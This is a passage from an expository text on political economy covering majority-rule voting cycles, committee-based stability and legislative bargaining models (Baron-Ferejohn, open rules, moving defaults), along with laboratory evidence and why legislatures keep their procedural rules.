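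Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered Tullock in the same year. They argued that real legislatures are stable because their rules prevent members from comparing every policy with every other. A majority of the council may prefer (2, 2.5) to (3, 2), but this preference has no effect if the council never votes between the two budgets. In their view, vote trading and coalition-building could not explain this stability, which came from rules that restricted such exchanges.

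The council example shows why trading can undermine stability. The move from (3, 2) to (2, 2.5) is a trade between P and R. Road spending falls by 1, which P wants and R slightly dislikes, and school spending rises by 0.5, which R wants and P slightly dislikes. Both gain overall, while Q loses.

P and R might try to make the same trade through separate votes. R would first help P reduce roads to 2, and P would then help R raise schools to 2.5. But after the first vote, P does better by breaking the promise, because (2, 2) is 1.41 from P's ideal and (2, 2.5) is 1.80 from it. R would then be 4.12 from R's ideal, further than at the start. If R expects this, R will refuse the trade. Rules that separate the issues therefore work partly because members cannot enforce promises about later votes.

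Shepsle and Weingast made the same point about real legislatures. Firms can take a broken contract to court, but members have no comparable remedy for a broken vote trade. Agreements that allow for every contingency also take a lot of work to write. A standing rule avoids much of this work because new groups of members do not have to renegotiate it. But if P and R could enforce their trade, the ban on joint proposals would no longer protect (3, 2).

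Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004) summarizes two of Tullock's essays on vote trading. In 1967, Tullock argued that voting rules prevent endless comparisons between pairs of policies and make outcomes far from the center unlikely, which is close to Shepsle and Weingast's position. By 1981, he was arguing that the problem does not arise when members trade votes or vote strategically, even without rules that impose stability.

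His argument about strategic voting was stronger. Members who looked ahead would refuse the first step towards (7, 5) without any special rule. But strategic voting does not by itself select one outcome. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1981) assumes that all members are fully strategic and finds that the way they construct an agenda still constrains what a majority can choose. Vote trading is a weaker explanation, because a trade such as P and R's can overturn a policy as well as protect one.

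### When the assumptions fail

Weingast writes in *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981* that the existence of structure-induced equilibria was once in doubt, "though no longer so". But in 1992 Douglas Dion found that the existence result fails under weaker assumptions, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

If the council gave a finance committee authority over both roads and schools, (2, 2.5) would fall within that committee's jurisdiction. An amendment could then change both figures, and (3, 2) would no longer be stable. No other budget would be stable either, because every budget loses to at least one other. A jurisdiction that covers two issues can therefore bring back the original problem within a single committee's bill.

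Cycles can also appear on one issue if someone's preferences have two peaks. Suppose a council must choose a low, medium or high school budget. One member wants it as low as possible. Another prefers medium, then high, then low. The third wants excellent public schools but would otherwise pay for private ones, so prefers high, then low, then medium. Low defeats medium, medium defeats high and high defeats low. Voting on schools and roads separately doesn't help, since the cycle is entirely within the school budget.

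Links between issues are a smaller problem for the theorem. If a member wants more roads only when the schools are large, a vote on schools may give the council a reason to reopen its decision on roads. Under Shepsle's other assumptions, there is still a combination that neither vote would change. But the members may have to vote on each issue more than once to reach it, and they may vote differently if they try to predict the later decisions.

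### Stability without committees

Legislatures might be stable even without strict jurisdictions. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, notes that few voting cycles have been found and that some of those findings are doubtful. He argues that early estimates made cycles look common because they treated every ranking of the alternatives as equally likely. People in the same society share values, and competition between two parties tends to reduce many disputes to a single left-right dimension. Some voting procedures also hide cycles, while supermajority requirements favor the existing policy.

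Grofman's most direct evidence comes from elections he studied with Scott Feld, in which voters ranked the candidates. Every election had a candidate whom a majority preferred to each of the others. In two-thirds of the elections, majority preferences contained no cycles, and in the worst case, cycles affected only 2 per cent of the possible groups of three candidates. A separate study of the 1980 American presidential candidates found voters with every possible ranking, yet the electorate's overall ranking followed a left-right order.

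These results make cycles among a short list of candidates look rare. They are less informative about budgets, which members can adjust by any amount and in several directions at once. Grofman accepts that a cycle may include every policy in such cases, but he still expects outcomes to be fairly stable and close to the center, for the reasons he and his coauthors gave in their work on the yolk. This is a looser kind of stability than Shepsle's, since policy could keep moving within a central region.

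The cost of passing laws could also explain why policies last. Cox and McCubbins cite Judith Sloss's 1973 work showing that even small costs can protect a policy when voters' preferences come close to producing an unbeaten one. Suppose council members support a new budget only if it brings them closer to their ideal by some minimum distance. A minimum of about 0.35 would protect a budget near (3.2, 2.8), and about 0.77 would protect (3, 2) without any rule on jurisdictions. Cox and McCubbins also report the usual complaint that, without a separate measure of the costs, one can call them high whenever policy is stable and low whenever it changes.

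Stable laws alone cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them predict stability. The explanations differ more over where policy should end up. If Q controls the roads committee, the council could keep spending 6 on roads indefinitely, far from what P and R want. The pull towards the center gives no reason to expect this. Evidence that committees can preserve policies most members dislike would therefore support Shepsle's account more than evidence that laws last a long time would.

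### Two shares at a time

Shepsle's method doesn't fit divide-the-dollar directly. The shares must sum to 1, so the players cannot raise one share without reducing another, which means the shares are not separate issues. Treating the shares of players 1 and 2 as the two issues and giving player 3 the remainder doesn't help, because any change to player 1's share would also change player 3's.

When three players divide a dollar, the closest equivalent to dividing the decision into separate issues is a rule that each amendment may change only two shares. Any amendment then takes money from one player and gives it to another, leaving the third player's share unchanged. One player votes for the amendment, one votes against it and one is indifferent. If an amendment needs two votes to pass and the indifferent player does not vote for it, no amendment can pass, so every division of the dollar is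 stable.

Under this rule, even the division that gives player 1 everything is stable. Players 2 and 3 would both gain by taking half each, but that proposal alters all three shares, so the rule forbids it. The equal division is stable for the same reason. The outcome in divide-the-dollar therefore depends entirely on the starting division. On the council, by contrast, the members' preferences determine the outcome, and separate votes on roads and schools lead to (3, 2) from any starting budget, provided no committee refuses to act.

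Even this stability depends on what indifferent players do. Suppose player 1 holds the whole dollar. Player 3 could vote to move half of it from player 1 to player 2, and player 2 could then vote to move the other half to player 3. Neither vote breaks the rule. Unlike P, who had a reason to break the promise to R once the first vote was over, player 2 loses nothing by keeping a promise to return the favor. If indifferent players help each other in this way, divisions can change again.

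The same rule would help more in the three-firm example, if the firms decided by majority vote and could not act outside it. Suppose A and B have a deal that gains them 2 each, in thousands of dollars. A and C could propose a three-way deal that raises A's gain to 2.5 and C's to 0.5 while leaving B's at 2. This changes only A's and C's gains, and both vote for it. Once the three firms share the full 5, any further change to two gains must hurt at least one of the two firms, so the deal lasts. But firms can normally sign contracts with each other without a vote, so someone would have to stop B and C from leaving to earn more as a pair. Vind thought this kind of restriction unrealistic.

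## Agenda rules and the power to propose

Rules about timing do more to prevent endless recontracting in divide-the-dollar than splitting the decision into separate issues, which does little. If the players know who may propose, when they will vote and what follows a vote, their bargaining can end at a predictable division even though the core is empty. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of such bargaining in 1989.

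### The closed rule

The simplest version of their model uses a closed rule, so nobody can amend a proposal. A member drawn at random, with equal chances for all, proposes a division, and everyone votes on it immediately. If a majority accepts, the members receive their shares and the game ends. If not, another draw picks a proposer for a new round, and this can go on indefinitely. As before, *δ* is the present value of receiving 1 in the next round.

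Suppose that three players behave the same way in every round, whatever has happened before, and that none of them favors one rival over another. If an offer is refused, the whole dollar is still available and all three are in the same position before the next proposer is drawn. The new round is therefore worth 1/3 to each on average, or *δ*/3 when discounted to the current round, so a player will vote for any offer of at least *δ*/3. The proposer needs one vote besides their own, so they offer *δ*/3 to one player and nothing to the other, and keep 1 − *δ*/3. The offer passes in the first round. *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2018) restates this three-player result.

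If the players are perfectly patient (*δ* = 1), the division is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Each player has a one in three chance of receiving each share, so a player's expected share is 1/3, which matches the value assumed for a new round.

With *n* members, where *n* is odd, a new round is worth 1/*n* to each. The proposer has to win over (*n* − 1)/2 others at a price of *δ*/*n* each and keeps

1 − *δ*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

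In Baron and Ferejohn (1989), the proposer always keeps at least half of the dollar. With 51 patient members, the proposer keeps about 51 cents, 25 others get about 2 cents each and the remaining 25 get nothing. Impatience helps the proposer, because members then lose more by refusing an offer.

The partner's share depends on the chance of becoming the next proposer. If player 1 made every proposal, the others would gain nothing by waiting, and player 1 could take the whole dollar. Real legislatures don't usually choose proposers by lot. Agranov (2020) notes that the United States Senate's appropriations committee has had only 35 chairmen since 1867.

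The prediction also depends on the assumption that players ignore the past. Without it, many other divisions are possible in equilibrium under the same procedure, because players can reward or punish one another for earlier proposals. Baron and Ferejohn thought such strategies too complicated to be plausible.

### Why the deal holds

Two players could do better than 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as is true of every division of the dollar. Player 3, for example, would be willing to offer player 2 half. Under the closed rule, player 3 cannot make that offer because acceptance has already ended the game. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, therefore places Baron and Ferejohn's model in a chapter on irreversible agreements and treats reversible ones separately.

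A final deal between two of the three firms would waste 1,000 dollars per period, as noted earlier, but the firms may still choose it. Suppose a randomly chosen firm proposes a deal with one or both of the others, every firm included must accept, and the first accepted deal ends the bargaining. If the firms are patient and expect a pair to form, a new round is worth about 1,333 dollars to each of them. The proposer therefore offers one partner 1,333 dollars and keeps about 2,667. Including the third firm would add 1,000 dollars to the total but cost the proposer another 1,333, so the proposer leaves it out.

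The partners' gains are the same as in Coase's settled cycle, but now no other pair forms after the first. The firms would reach the efficient three-way deal if they were impatient. When *δ* is 0.6 or less, the third firm accepts 1 or less, so the proposer loses nothing by including it. Ray's book explores this kind of failure, in which people bargain to an inefficient agreement even though they know everything relevant and can make binding agreements at no cost.

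### Letting members amend

Under an open rule, members can change a proposal before the final vote. After someone makes a proposal, a random draw selects another member, who can either second it, which brings it to an immediate vote, or offer an amendment. If they offer an amendment, all members vote on which version to keep. That version goes to the next round, where another member may second or amend it.

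The open rule gives the excluded player a chance to replace the proposal. In the closed-rule game, player 3 could only vote against the split of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and lose. Now player 3 has an even chance of being drawn and, if drawn, will substitute a proposal that gives them more. The same move kept the players recontracting in the original game, but here it comes before the final vote.

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, work out the equilibrium when each new proposer picks partners at random. For three patient players, let *V* be the average value of having one's own proposal under discussion, and *W* the average value to each of the others. Delay costs nothing, so *V* + 2*W* = 1. A partner who amends becomes the new proposer, so the partner must receive *V* to second the proposal instead. That leaves 1 − *V* for the proposer. Half the time the draw picks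 the partner and the proposal passes. Otherwise it picks the excluded player, who takes over, and the original proposer's prospects fall to *W*. Therefore

*V* = (1 − *V*)/2 + *W*/2,

which gives *V* = 3/7. The proposer asks for 4/7 and offers 3/7 to one partner. On average, the players go through one amendment before they agree.

When delay is expensive, it can pay to satisfy everyone. The table compares the proposals in divide-the-dollar, with the proposer's share first.

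| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly patient players (*δ* = 1) | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 4/7, 3/7, 0 |
| Impatient players (*δ* = 1/2) | 5/6, 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

In the bottom right case, either of the other players could amend the proposal and get 1/2, but only a round later, when it would be worth 1/4. The proposer already offers them 1/4 each, so both are willing to second it. In these examples, an open rule always lowers the proposer's share, but it enlarges the coalition only when the players are impatient enough.

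Britz and Gersbach show that some members will vote for a proposal they would not second, contrary to what Baron and Ferejohn had assumed. These members would amend the proposal if the draw picked them, but would vote for it once someone else had seconded it, because its defeat would mean starting again. A proposer can therefore offer a few members enough to second the proposal and offer others only the smaller amount needed to win their votes.

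In a legislature of 51 patient members, the proposer asks for a share of 0.27, about half as much as under the closed rule. Seven members receive 0.054 each, enough for them to second the proposal. Another 18 receive 0.02 each for their votes, and 25 get nothing. By Baron and Ferejohn's reasoning, 25 members would have had an incentive to second. With only seven, the chance that a proposal gets past the draw falls from one half to 14 per cent, and the expected delay rises from one round to about six.

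These delays can outweigh the gain in equality. With 51 members and *δ* = 1/2, the expected delay under the open rule is four rounds, and the dollar is worth on average a third of its original value by the time members share it. The first proposer does far worse than under the closed rule, and every other member's expected payoff is slightly lower, at 0.0047 instead of 0.0049. Britz and Gersbach study one family of equilibria and do not rule out others, which might have different delays and payoffs.

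### When the last division becomes the default

Both rules end the bargaining once a majority has accepted a seconded or unamendable proposal. Kalandrakis (2001) models bargaining that continues after an agreement in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, published in 2004 as *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*. Three players divide a new dollar in every period. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, and a majority can accept it. If the proposal fails, the players divide the dollar as they did in the previous period. An accepted division therefore lasts only until a majority accepts another.

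Suppose players 1 and 2 took half each last period, and the draw now picks player 1, who proposes to take everything. Player 2 objects, but player 3 votes in favor despite getting nothing under either split.

Player 3 has a reason to do this. If player 3 becomes the proposer next period while players 1 and 2 still hold half each, player 3 will have to give one of them 1/2 for their vote. If player 1 holds everything, player 3 can get player 2's vote for nothing and take the whole dollar. At *δ* = 0.9, player 3's expected income from future periods is worth about 3.19 if the equal split between the other two survives and 3.33 if player 1 takes everything. Starting from a division of 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, player 3 would even give up the 0.09 today, at the same *δ*, to help player 1 take the whole dollar.

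Once one player has the whole dollar, the randomly drawn proposer takes all of it in every subsequent period, with the support of a player who had nothing to lose. The winner changes two-thirds of the time. Kalandrakis shows that, from any starting division, the players reach this state within 2.5 periods on average, however patient they are.

With a moving default, the proposer is still drawn at random and still needs a majority, but can win a vote with a smaller offer than under the closed rule. Under the closed rule, a partner who accepts gives up the chance to make the next proposal, so the proposer has to offer them 1/3. With a moving default, there will be another draw whether or not the partner accepts. The partner gives up only their share in the last division, and a player whose share was zero gives up nothing. The closed-rule division therefore lasts because acceptance is final,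 and random proposals and majority voting would not stabilize it by themselves.

The players still move among only three divisions, whereas a reader of McKelvey's theorems might expect them to move through every possible one. A moving default also does not always lead to extremes. Baron found in 1996 that on a single issue, such as the council's road spending, policy moves to the middle position and stays there. Kalandrakis suggests that this difference may explain why legislatures often decide budgets against a fixed default, such as no spending, and let other laws continue until someone changes them.

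### Divisions that last without a final vote

Kalandrakis described one equilibrium, but players with different expectations can behave very differently under almost the same rules. Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann studied committees that leave a division in place even though they can amend it in every period.

Suppose players 1 and 2 receive 0.4 each and player 3 receives 0.2. Everyone expects any division with two shares of 0.4 and one of 0.2 to last. If the players ever adopt a division with other shares, everyone expects the next proposer to return to this pattern by taking 0.4, giving 0.4 to a randomly chosen partner and leaving 0.2 for the third player.

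Players 1 and 2 could take player 3's share and hold 0.5 each, but only for one period. Taking it would reopen the question of who gets the low share, so each would then have a one-in-three chance of being left with that share for good, and would average 1/3 instead of 0.4. Even the whole dollar for one period would not be worth this risk to a player with *δ* above 0.9. Players 1 and 2 therefore leave player 3's share alone out of self-interest.

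Player 3 will support any proposal that brings about a new draw, but no other player will. The example works only if player 1 votes against proposals that merely swap the shares of players 2 and 3, to which player 1 is indifferent. In Kalandrakis's equilibrium, by contrast, indifferent players vote for a change. The stable set described earlier, made up of three equal splits between two players, can last in the same way if *δ* is above 0.75.

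In 2017, Daniel Diermeier, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin found a similar motive in a model where some players have a veto. Players without a veto protect each other's property because each expects that taking from one of them would eventually expose the rest. Giving another player a veto can break up such a group and make property less secure, even though more people have the formal power to defend their own.

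*Dynamic Coalitions* (Baron and Bowen, 2013) describes equilibria in which the same majority supports its policy throughout the game, even though the legislature could change the division in every period.

Players who dislike risk have a further reason to share. In Kalandrakis's equilibrium, each player gets the whole dollar a third of the time and nothing otherwise, whereas a risk-averse player would prefer to receive 1/3 every time. Battaglini and Palfrey (2011), in *The dynamics of distributive politics*, computed equilibria in which three players repeatedly divide 60 units and *δ* is 0.83. When players cared only about their average income, the long-run chance that a given player received between 20 and 40 units was zero. When they were strongly averse to risk, it was over 96 per cent. A risk-averse proposer leaves the others a substantial share because players with something to lose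 are harder to recruit for the next proposal. Once the players reached a nearly equal three-way division, they had a 98 per cent chance of staying there in the next period.

With a moving default, whether a division lasts depends on what players expect and how much they dislike risk, as well as on the rules. The same procedure can produce a new winner in most periods or a settlement that nobody disturbs. Under the closed rule, a division lasts regardless of what players expect, because no further bargaining follows.

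### Open and closed rules in the laboratory

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested Baron and Ferejohn's predictions with students in Pittsburgh. Groups of five divided 25 dollars by majority vote, and the sum shrank by a fifth after every round that ended without agreement. Four groups used the closed rule and four used the open rule. Most groups played 15 separate games, and the students received their earnings from four of them.

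The table compares the results with the predictions. The average shares come from accepted proposals, and the figures for excluding two members come from the last five elections.

| | Closed: predicted | Closed: observed | Open: predicted | Open: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Largest share for anyone else | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Agreement in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |
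| Proposals giving two members little or nothing | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |

The rules changed outcomes in the direction Baron and Ferejohn predicted. Under the closed rule, proposers took more, groups agreed sooner, and proposers increasingly learned to leave two members out. Under the open rule, most groups kept at least four members in the coalition, which also explains why proposals survived more often than expected.

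Proposers used much less of their power than the model allowed. Under the closed rule, their predicted advantage over an equal share of 5 dollars was 12 dollars, but they gained 3.30 dollars, a little over a quarter of that. Under the open rule, they gained 1.21 dollars of a predicted 8, or about 15 per cent.

Voters were responsible for part of this. In the first round, they rejected every offer below 4 dollars under both rules and accepted nearly every offer of 5 dollars or more. Many voters refused exactly 4 dollars, the amount a partner is predicted to receive under the closed rule. They seem to have treated an equal share as the least they should accept, without calculating what a new round would be worth. Under the open rule, the same habit led them to accept 5 dollars when their position was worth 6 in the model.

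But voters would have let proposers take more than they did. Judging by how members voted under the closed rule, a proposal that gave the proposer 15 dollars and two partners 5 dollars each had an 87 per cent chance of passing, yet almost nobody proposed it. In the last five elections, even the proposers who left two members out asked for an average of only 10.37 dollars for themselves.

A second experiment, which used only the closed rule, ran for 25 elections to give students more time to learn. It included a graduate student who followed a set program of increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, proposers were asking for 12.05 dollars, against 9.22 at the end of the first experiment. This was nearly 60 per cent of the predicted advantage. The graduate student proposed the predicted division, or something close to it, three times, and partners rejected it each time. Proposals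 of 15, 5 and 5 passed all three times. Proposers move towards the prediction as they gain experience, but they seem likely to stop short of it because voters refuse to accept much less than an equal share.

Under the open rule, it also made sense for proposers to be generous. Given what proposers actually asked for, a nearly equal division earned them 6.14 dollars on average. Leaving two members out would have earned them only 5.03 dollars, since either of those members might have had the chance to amend the proposal.

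### A moving default in the laboratory

Battaglini and Palfrey ran their experiment with students at Princeton. In each round, committees of three divided 60 units by majority vote between a randomly selected member's proposal and the default, which was the previous round's division. The computer picked the first default at random. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 75 per cent in most sessions and 83 per cent in one.

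In two sessions, the committees could choose among only four divisions. One version offered an equal three-way split and the three ways of giving 30 units to each of two members. Any two-way split can defeat the equal split, so committees were predicted to abandon equality at once and never return to it. The other version replaced the two-way splits with divisions that gave one member 30 units and the other two 15 each. In this version the equal split defeats every alternative, so a committee that starts there should stay. The standard model, which assumes that players care only about their average income, predicted the difference between the two versions and many other features of the results.

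The model did less well in the three sessions where committees could divide the 60 units in any whole numbers. It predicted that one member would take nearly everything in each round, as in Kalandrakis's equilibrium, but committees rarely chose such divisions and often shared the units evenly among all three members. The default also changed much less often than it would have with a new winner in most rounds.

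Students whom the default favored tended to propose divisions that benefited themselves at the others' expense, and voters overwhelmingly chose whichever option paid them more in the current round. Battaglini and Palfrey therefore find little sign of a taste for fairness and attribute the equal divisions to risk aversion. This explanation fits their data, but it requires people to be quite cautious about modest sums, since average earnings were about 30 dollars, including a 10-dollar fee for showing up.

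The voting pattern also makes it unlikely that voters were protecting each other's shares, as players 1 and 2 do in the example above. A voter who considers only the current round will vote for a two-way split that raises their share from 20 to 30. If equal divisions lasted among such voters, proposers must often have chosen not to offer them such a split.

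## Why members keep rules they could vote to change

Committees and agenda rules can stop a majority from undoing a decision, but in many legislatures a majority can also change the rules. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), the political scientist William Riker used this to object to theories like Shepsle's, which explain stable policies by the rules that protect them. He argued that if members choose their rules by vote, the rules should be as unstable as the policies.

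### Riker's objection

The argument assumes that members choose their own rules, can foresee which policy each set of rules will produce, and care about rules only because of those policies. A majority that prefers one policy to another will then prefer the rules that lead to it. If majority preferences over policies cycle, preferences over rules can cycle too. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes".

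The council of P, Q and R can go through such a cycle. Separate votes on roads and schools lead to a budget of (3, 2), and separate votes on the total and the difference lead to (3.5, 3.5). Suppose the council could also vote on road spending plus four times school spending, and then on four times road spending minus school spending. The middle positions are 13 and 6, which give a budget of about (2.2, 2.7). The table shows each member's distance from their ideal.

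| What the council votes on | Budget | P | Q | R | Who prefers this to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, then schools | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 4.00 | |
| Weighted total, then weighted difference | (2.2, 2.7) | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.40 | P and R |
| Total, then difference | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.54 | 2.12 | 2.55 | Q and R |
| Roads, then schools | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 4.00 | P and Q |

Each rule produces a stable budget for as long as the council keeps it, but a majority always prefers one of the other rules.

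Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, agreed that losers have reason to attack the rules. They added that losers can leave the group, introduce new alternatives, change how people think about the issue, or take the decision to another body. Most equilibrium theories hold all of these things fixed. But Fiorina and Shepsle were less troubled than Riker by the lack of a perfectly stable outcome, and they thought political scientists could explain regular patterns in politics without one.

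### Can a majority bind itself?

Some groups don't fully control their own rules. For example, a court can hold a company's board to the company's charter. But the Constitution lets each chamber of the United States Congress set its own procedures. The House of Representatives has made its standing rules hard to amend by requiring unanimous consent, a two-thirds vote to suspend the rules, or a report from the Rules Committee. Cox and McCubbins explain that these requirements may not be enough for Riker, because a majority that wanted to ignore them could vote down every objection that it was breaking them.

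*The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) describes how majorities have done much the same in practice. In January 1890, House Democrats were blocking business by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, making the chamber appear to lack a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. In one vote, 161 members voted yes, 2 voted no and 165 were present but did not vote. Speaker Thomas Reed told the clerk to count the silent members as present and declared the motion passed. The standing rules did not provide for this, but a majority of those voting set aside an appeal against his decision. Two weeks later, the House added the practice to its rules.

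The Senate had a stronger safeguard. Its rules carried over from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a rule change took two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1975, reformers moved to cut off debate on a proposed change immediately, and a majority set aside the objection that this broke the rules. The senators then compromised. They lowered the threshold for ending debate on ordinary business to three-fifths of all senators but kept the two-thirds threshold for rule changes, even though a majority had shown that it could get around it.

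In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson defined a voting rule as self-stable if it would survive a vote held under that same rule. Suppose a club of five can require three, four or five votes to pass a motion. Two members want the threshold to be as low as possible, and three want it as high as possible. A threshold of three is not self-stable, because the three who want a higher one have enough votes to raise it. A threshold of four is self-stable, because neither side has the four votes needed to change it.

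But this works only if the three members accept that they need a fourth vote. If they announced a new threshold and acted on it, the other two could do little to stop them without outside help. Self-stability therefore explains why members who follow a rule might be unable to replace it, but not why they follow it.

### Cost and uncertainty

Riker expected rules to be less stable than they look but slower to change than policies. One reason they change slowly is that assembling a majority takes effort. Suppose each council member who supports a change of rules counts that effort as equal to 0.2 in distance. P would gain only 0.16 from the first change in the table, so P would no longer join R. Q would gain only 0.12 from the last change, so Q would no longer join P. The council could then keep whichever rule it had first, whether that was voting on roads and schools or voting on the total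 and the difference.

As with switching costs between deals, this protection doesn't depend on how good the rule is. A new rule also affects many later decisions, so more is at stake than in a single vote. A switching cost that discourages members from reopening one budget may not discourage them from changing how they make every future budget.

Members may also be unable to foresee what a new rule would do. Cox and McCubbins report Shepsle's 1986 argument that cautious members will tend to keep their current rules for this reason. The same rules can support several patterns of behavior, and members know which pattern their current rules have produced but would have to guess about an untried rule.

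Uncertainty about who would lose from a change can protect a rule, even among members who don't mind risk. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle draws on a 1991 result by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose a change would make two of three members better off by 1 each and leave the third worse off by 3. If everyone knows who the loser will be, the change passes by two votes to one. If each member is equally likely to be the loser, each expects to lose 1/3 on average, and all three vote against it. In divide-the-dollar, members who didn't know their future positions would have no reason to disagree about rules that treated everyone alike, since each could expect 1/3 of the dollar on average. But a member who later lost under the chosen rule would again have a reason to try to change it.

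Shepsle also distinguishes revising a rule from breaking it once. Senators have reason to oppose abolishing the filibuster, the practice of delaying a bill by prolonging debate, because they may need it in a future dispute. They may still help a majority get around it today, when the consequences are easier to predict. Uncertainty about the future therefore protects rules better against repeal than against occasional violations.

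### Rules as expectations

In *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, Shepsle (2005) contrasts two views of institutions. In the first, which he associates with the economic historian Douglass North, the players take the rules as given. The rules are a script that specifies who acts, when, and what they may do, and the theory predicts what follows. Shepsle took this approach in his 1979 work on committees. In the second view, rules are simply the ways the players are willing to play.

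As a child, Shepsle played baseball next to a creek, and when a ball went into the water, the runner could advance one extra base. On some days, the boy who owned the bat and ball might insist that a ball in the creek count as a home run. The others might have to agree if he could take the equipment home and end the game, so the old rule lasted only while nobody who could overturn it wanted to.

Schotter's *The economic theory of social institutions* treats institutions as regular patterns of behavior that people tacitly create to solve recurring problems. Randall Calvert took a similar view in 1995, writing in a passage Shepsle quotes that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", only people acting on what they expect others to do. This view has to explain why members comply, whereas the first view assumes that they do.

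Suppose the three firms have a rule that no firm signs a contract without the other two, and they split their joint gain of 5 equally. B and C could break the rule and take 2 each, up from 1.67. But suppose everyone expects that a breach would end three-way deals for good, and that a randomly chosen pair would work together in each later period. Each firm would then average 1.33 per period. B and C would gain 0.33 once and lose 0.33 on average in every later period, so they would keep the rule if the discount factor *δ* were at least 1/2.

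If the firms have these expectations, the rule holds without a court to enforce it. As with Coase's cycle, though, the threat is weak if the firms would soon return to a three-way deal. Suitable expectations could also sustain many other rules, so it is hard to predict which rule a group will adopt, even though it is easy to explain the rule this way afterward.

A rule can also change the conditions that support it. Greif and Laitin argue that theories of institutions as equilibria need to take more account of such changes. The Senate's 1975 reform may be an example. By making it easier to end debate, it gave opponents of bills more reason to look for ways to delay them afterwards. In 1977, two senators did this with hundreds of amendments to a natural gas bill, holding up the Senate for 13 days. The majority leader and the vice president stopped them with a procedure that the rules did not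 clearly allow. The Senate formally limited the delaying tactic two years later.

### When one change leads to another

Members may keep a rule they dislike because they fear what would come after it. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this motive in 2012 with an example about the spread of political power. In a version with illustrative numbers, an elite gets 2 per period under an absolute monarchy, 3 under a constitutional monarchy and 1 under democracy. The middle class gets 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Moving to a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy in the next period. The elite would then get 3 once and 1 from then on, which is worse than 2 forever if *δ* is above 1/2. A patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups would prefer a constitutional one.

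This fear cannot reliably stop the council's cycle. P might refuse to move from votes on roads and schools to the weighted votes, knowing that Q and R would then move to votes on the total and the difference, which P likes least. If this made the votes on roads and schools permanent, P and Q could safely return to them from the total and the difference. R would foresee this and refuse to leave the weighted votes, so those would be permanent too. But then P would have nothing to fear from moving to the weighted votes, and P and R would make that change, so the votes on roads and schools could not be permanent. The same reasoning applies to the other two rules, provided the members are patient and their behavior depends only on the rule in force. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin avoided this problem by assuming that preferences contain no such cycles.

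### Why a majority might accept unequal powers

Majorities give extra power to chairs and committees whose views differ from their own, even when they can change their procedures at any time. *Procedural Choice in Majoritarian Organizations* (Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu, 2012), an early version of an article published in 2015, offers an explanation based on risk. In the model, members with different views on a single issue start with equal chances to propose. They can vote to give some members a greater chance and can later vote to abandon that arrangement.

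When a proposal fails, discussion may end with the existing policy still in place, so a proposer can get the others to accept a policy some distance from the middle. If all members have equal rights to propose, nobody knows in which direction policy will go. Suppose three members want policies of −1, 0 and 1, and equal rights would produce each of these with equal probability, while a permanent chair would always produce 0.5. If a member's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal, the middle member expects to lose 0.67 under equal rights and only 0.25 under the chair. The middle member would do even better as chair, but whoever proposes the procedure can also design it to favour themselves.

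Diermeier and colleagues prove that the majority will not abandon its procedure later if a failed proposal about procedure is unlikely to end the talks, or if major issues come up often. In these cases, the middle member has more influence over the procedure at the start and less reason to replace it, so the procedure lasts without outside enforcement.

They also cite figures on how rarely the House takes bills away from its committees. Between 1931 and 1998, members filed 540 petitions to do so. Of these, 46 got enough signatures, and 26 of those won a majority vote. This fits the idea that most members accept committee power. But committees may have released bills to avoid losing a petition, in which case they had less power than the figures suggest.

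The model is a better explanation of biased procedures than an answer to Riker, because it assumes a single issue on which the middle member is decisive. Divide-the-dollar has no such member. Suppose the three players vote on each player's odds in a draw for permanent proposer. The winner can then take the whole dollar, so a one-in-three chance of winning is worth a third of a dollar on average. If the players care only about their average income, choosing the odds is the same problem as dividing the dollar, and whatever odds are chosen, some pair can both do better by voting for different ones.

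A group that can freely revise its procedures may also settle on a very unequal one. Anesi and Peter Buisseret model a group negotiating with an outsider. In their model, decisive members give up their influence over proposals one after another until a single member has all the authority. They do this to reduce the risk that the talks fail.

### Committee rights in place of contracts

Committees may also last because they let members make trades that would otherwise fail. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, describe one group of legislators who want dams and bridges and another who want a regulatory agency that helps their voters. The two groups could vote for each other's projects. But once the dams are built, the first group could join other members to abolish the agency. The second group may foresee this and refuse the trade.

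Bills also change before they pass, and a legislator may claim that voters at home have turned against the new version, a claim the other side can't easily check. The bill's drafters may also use the votes promised to them to add benefits for themselves. Legislators can put some trades into a single bill, as they often do with local building projects, but not every trade can be completed in one vote. Weingast and Marshall accept that concern for future dealings helps, but think it is too weak when members have private information and cannot plan for every event. In the period they studied, about a tenth of the members of Congress also left each term.

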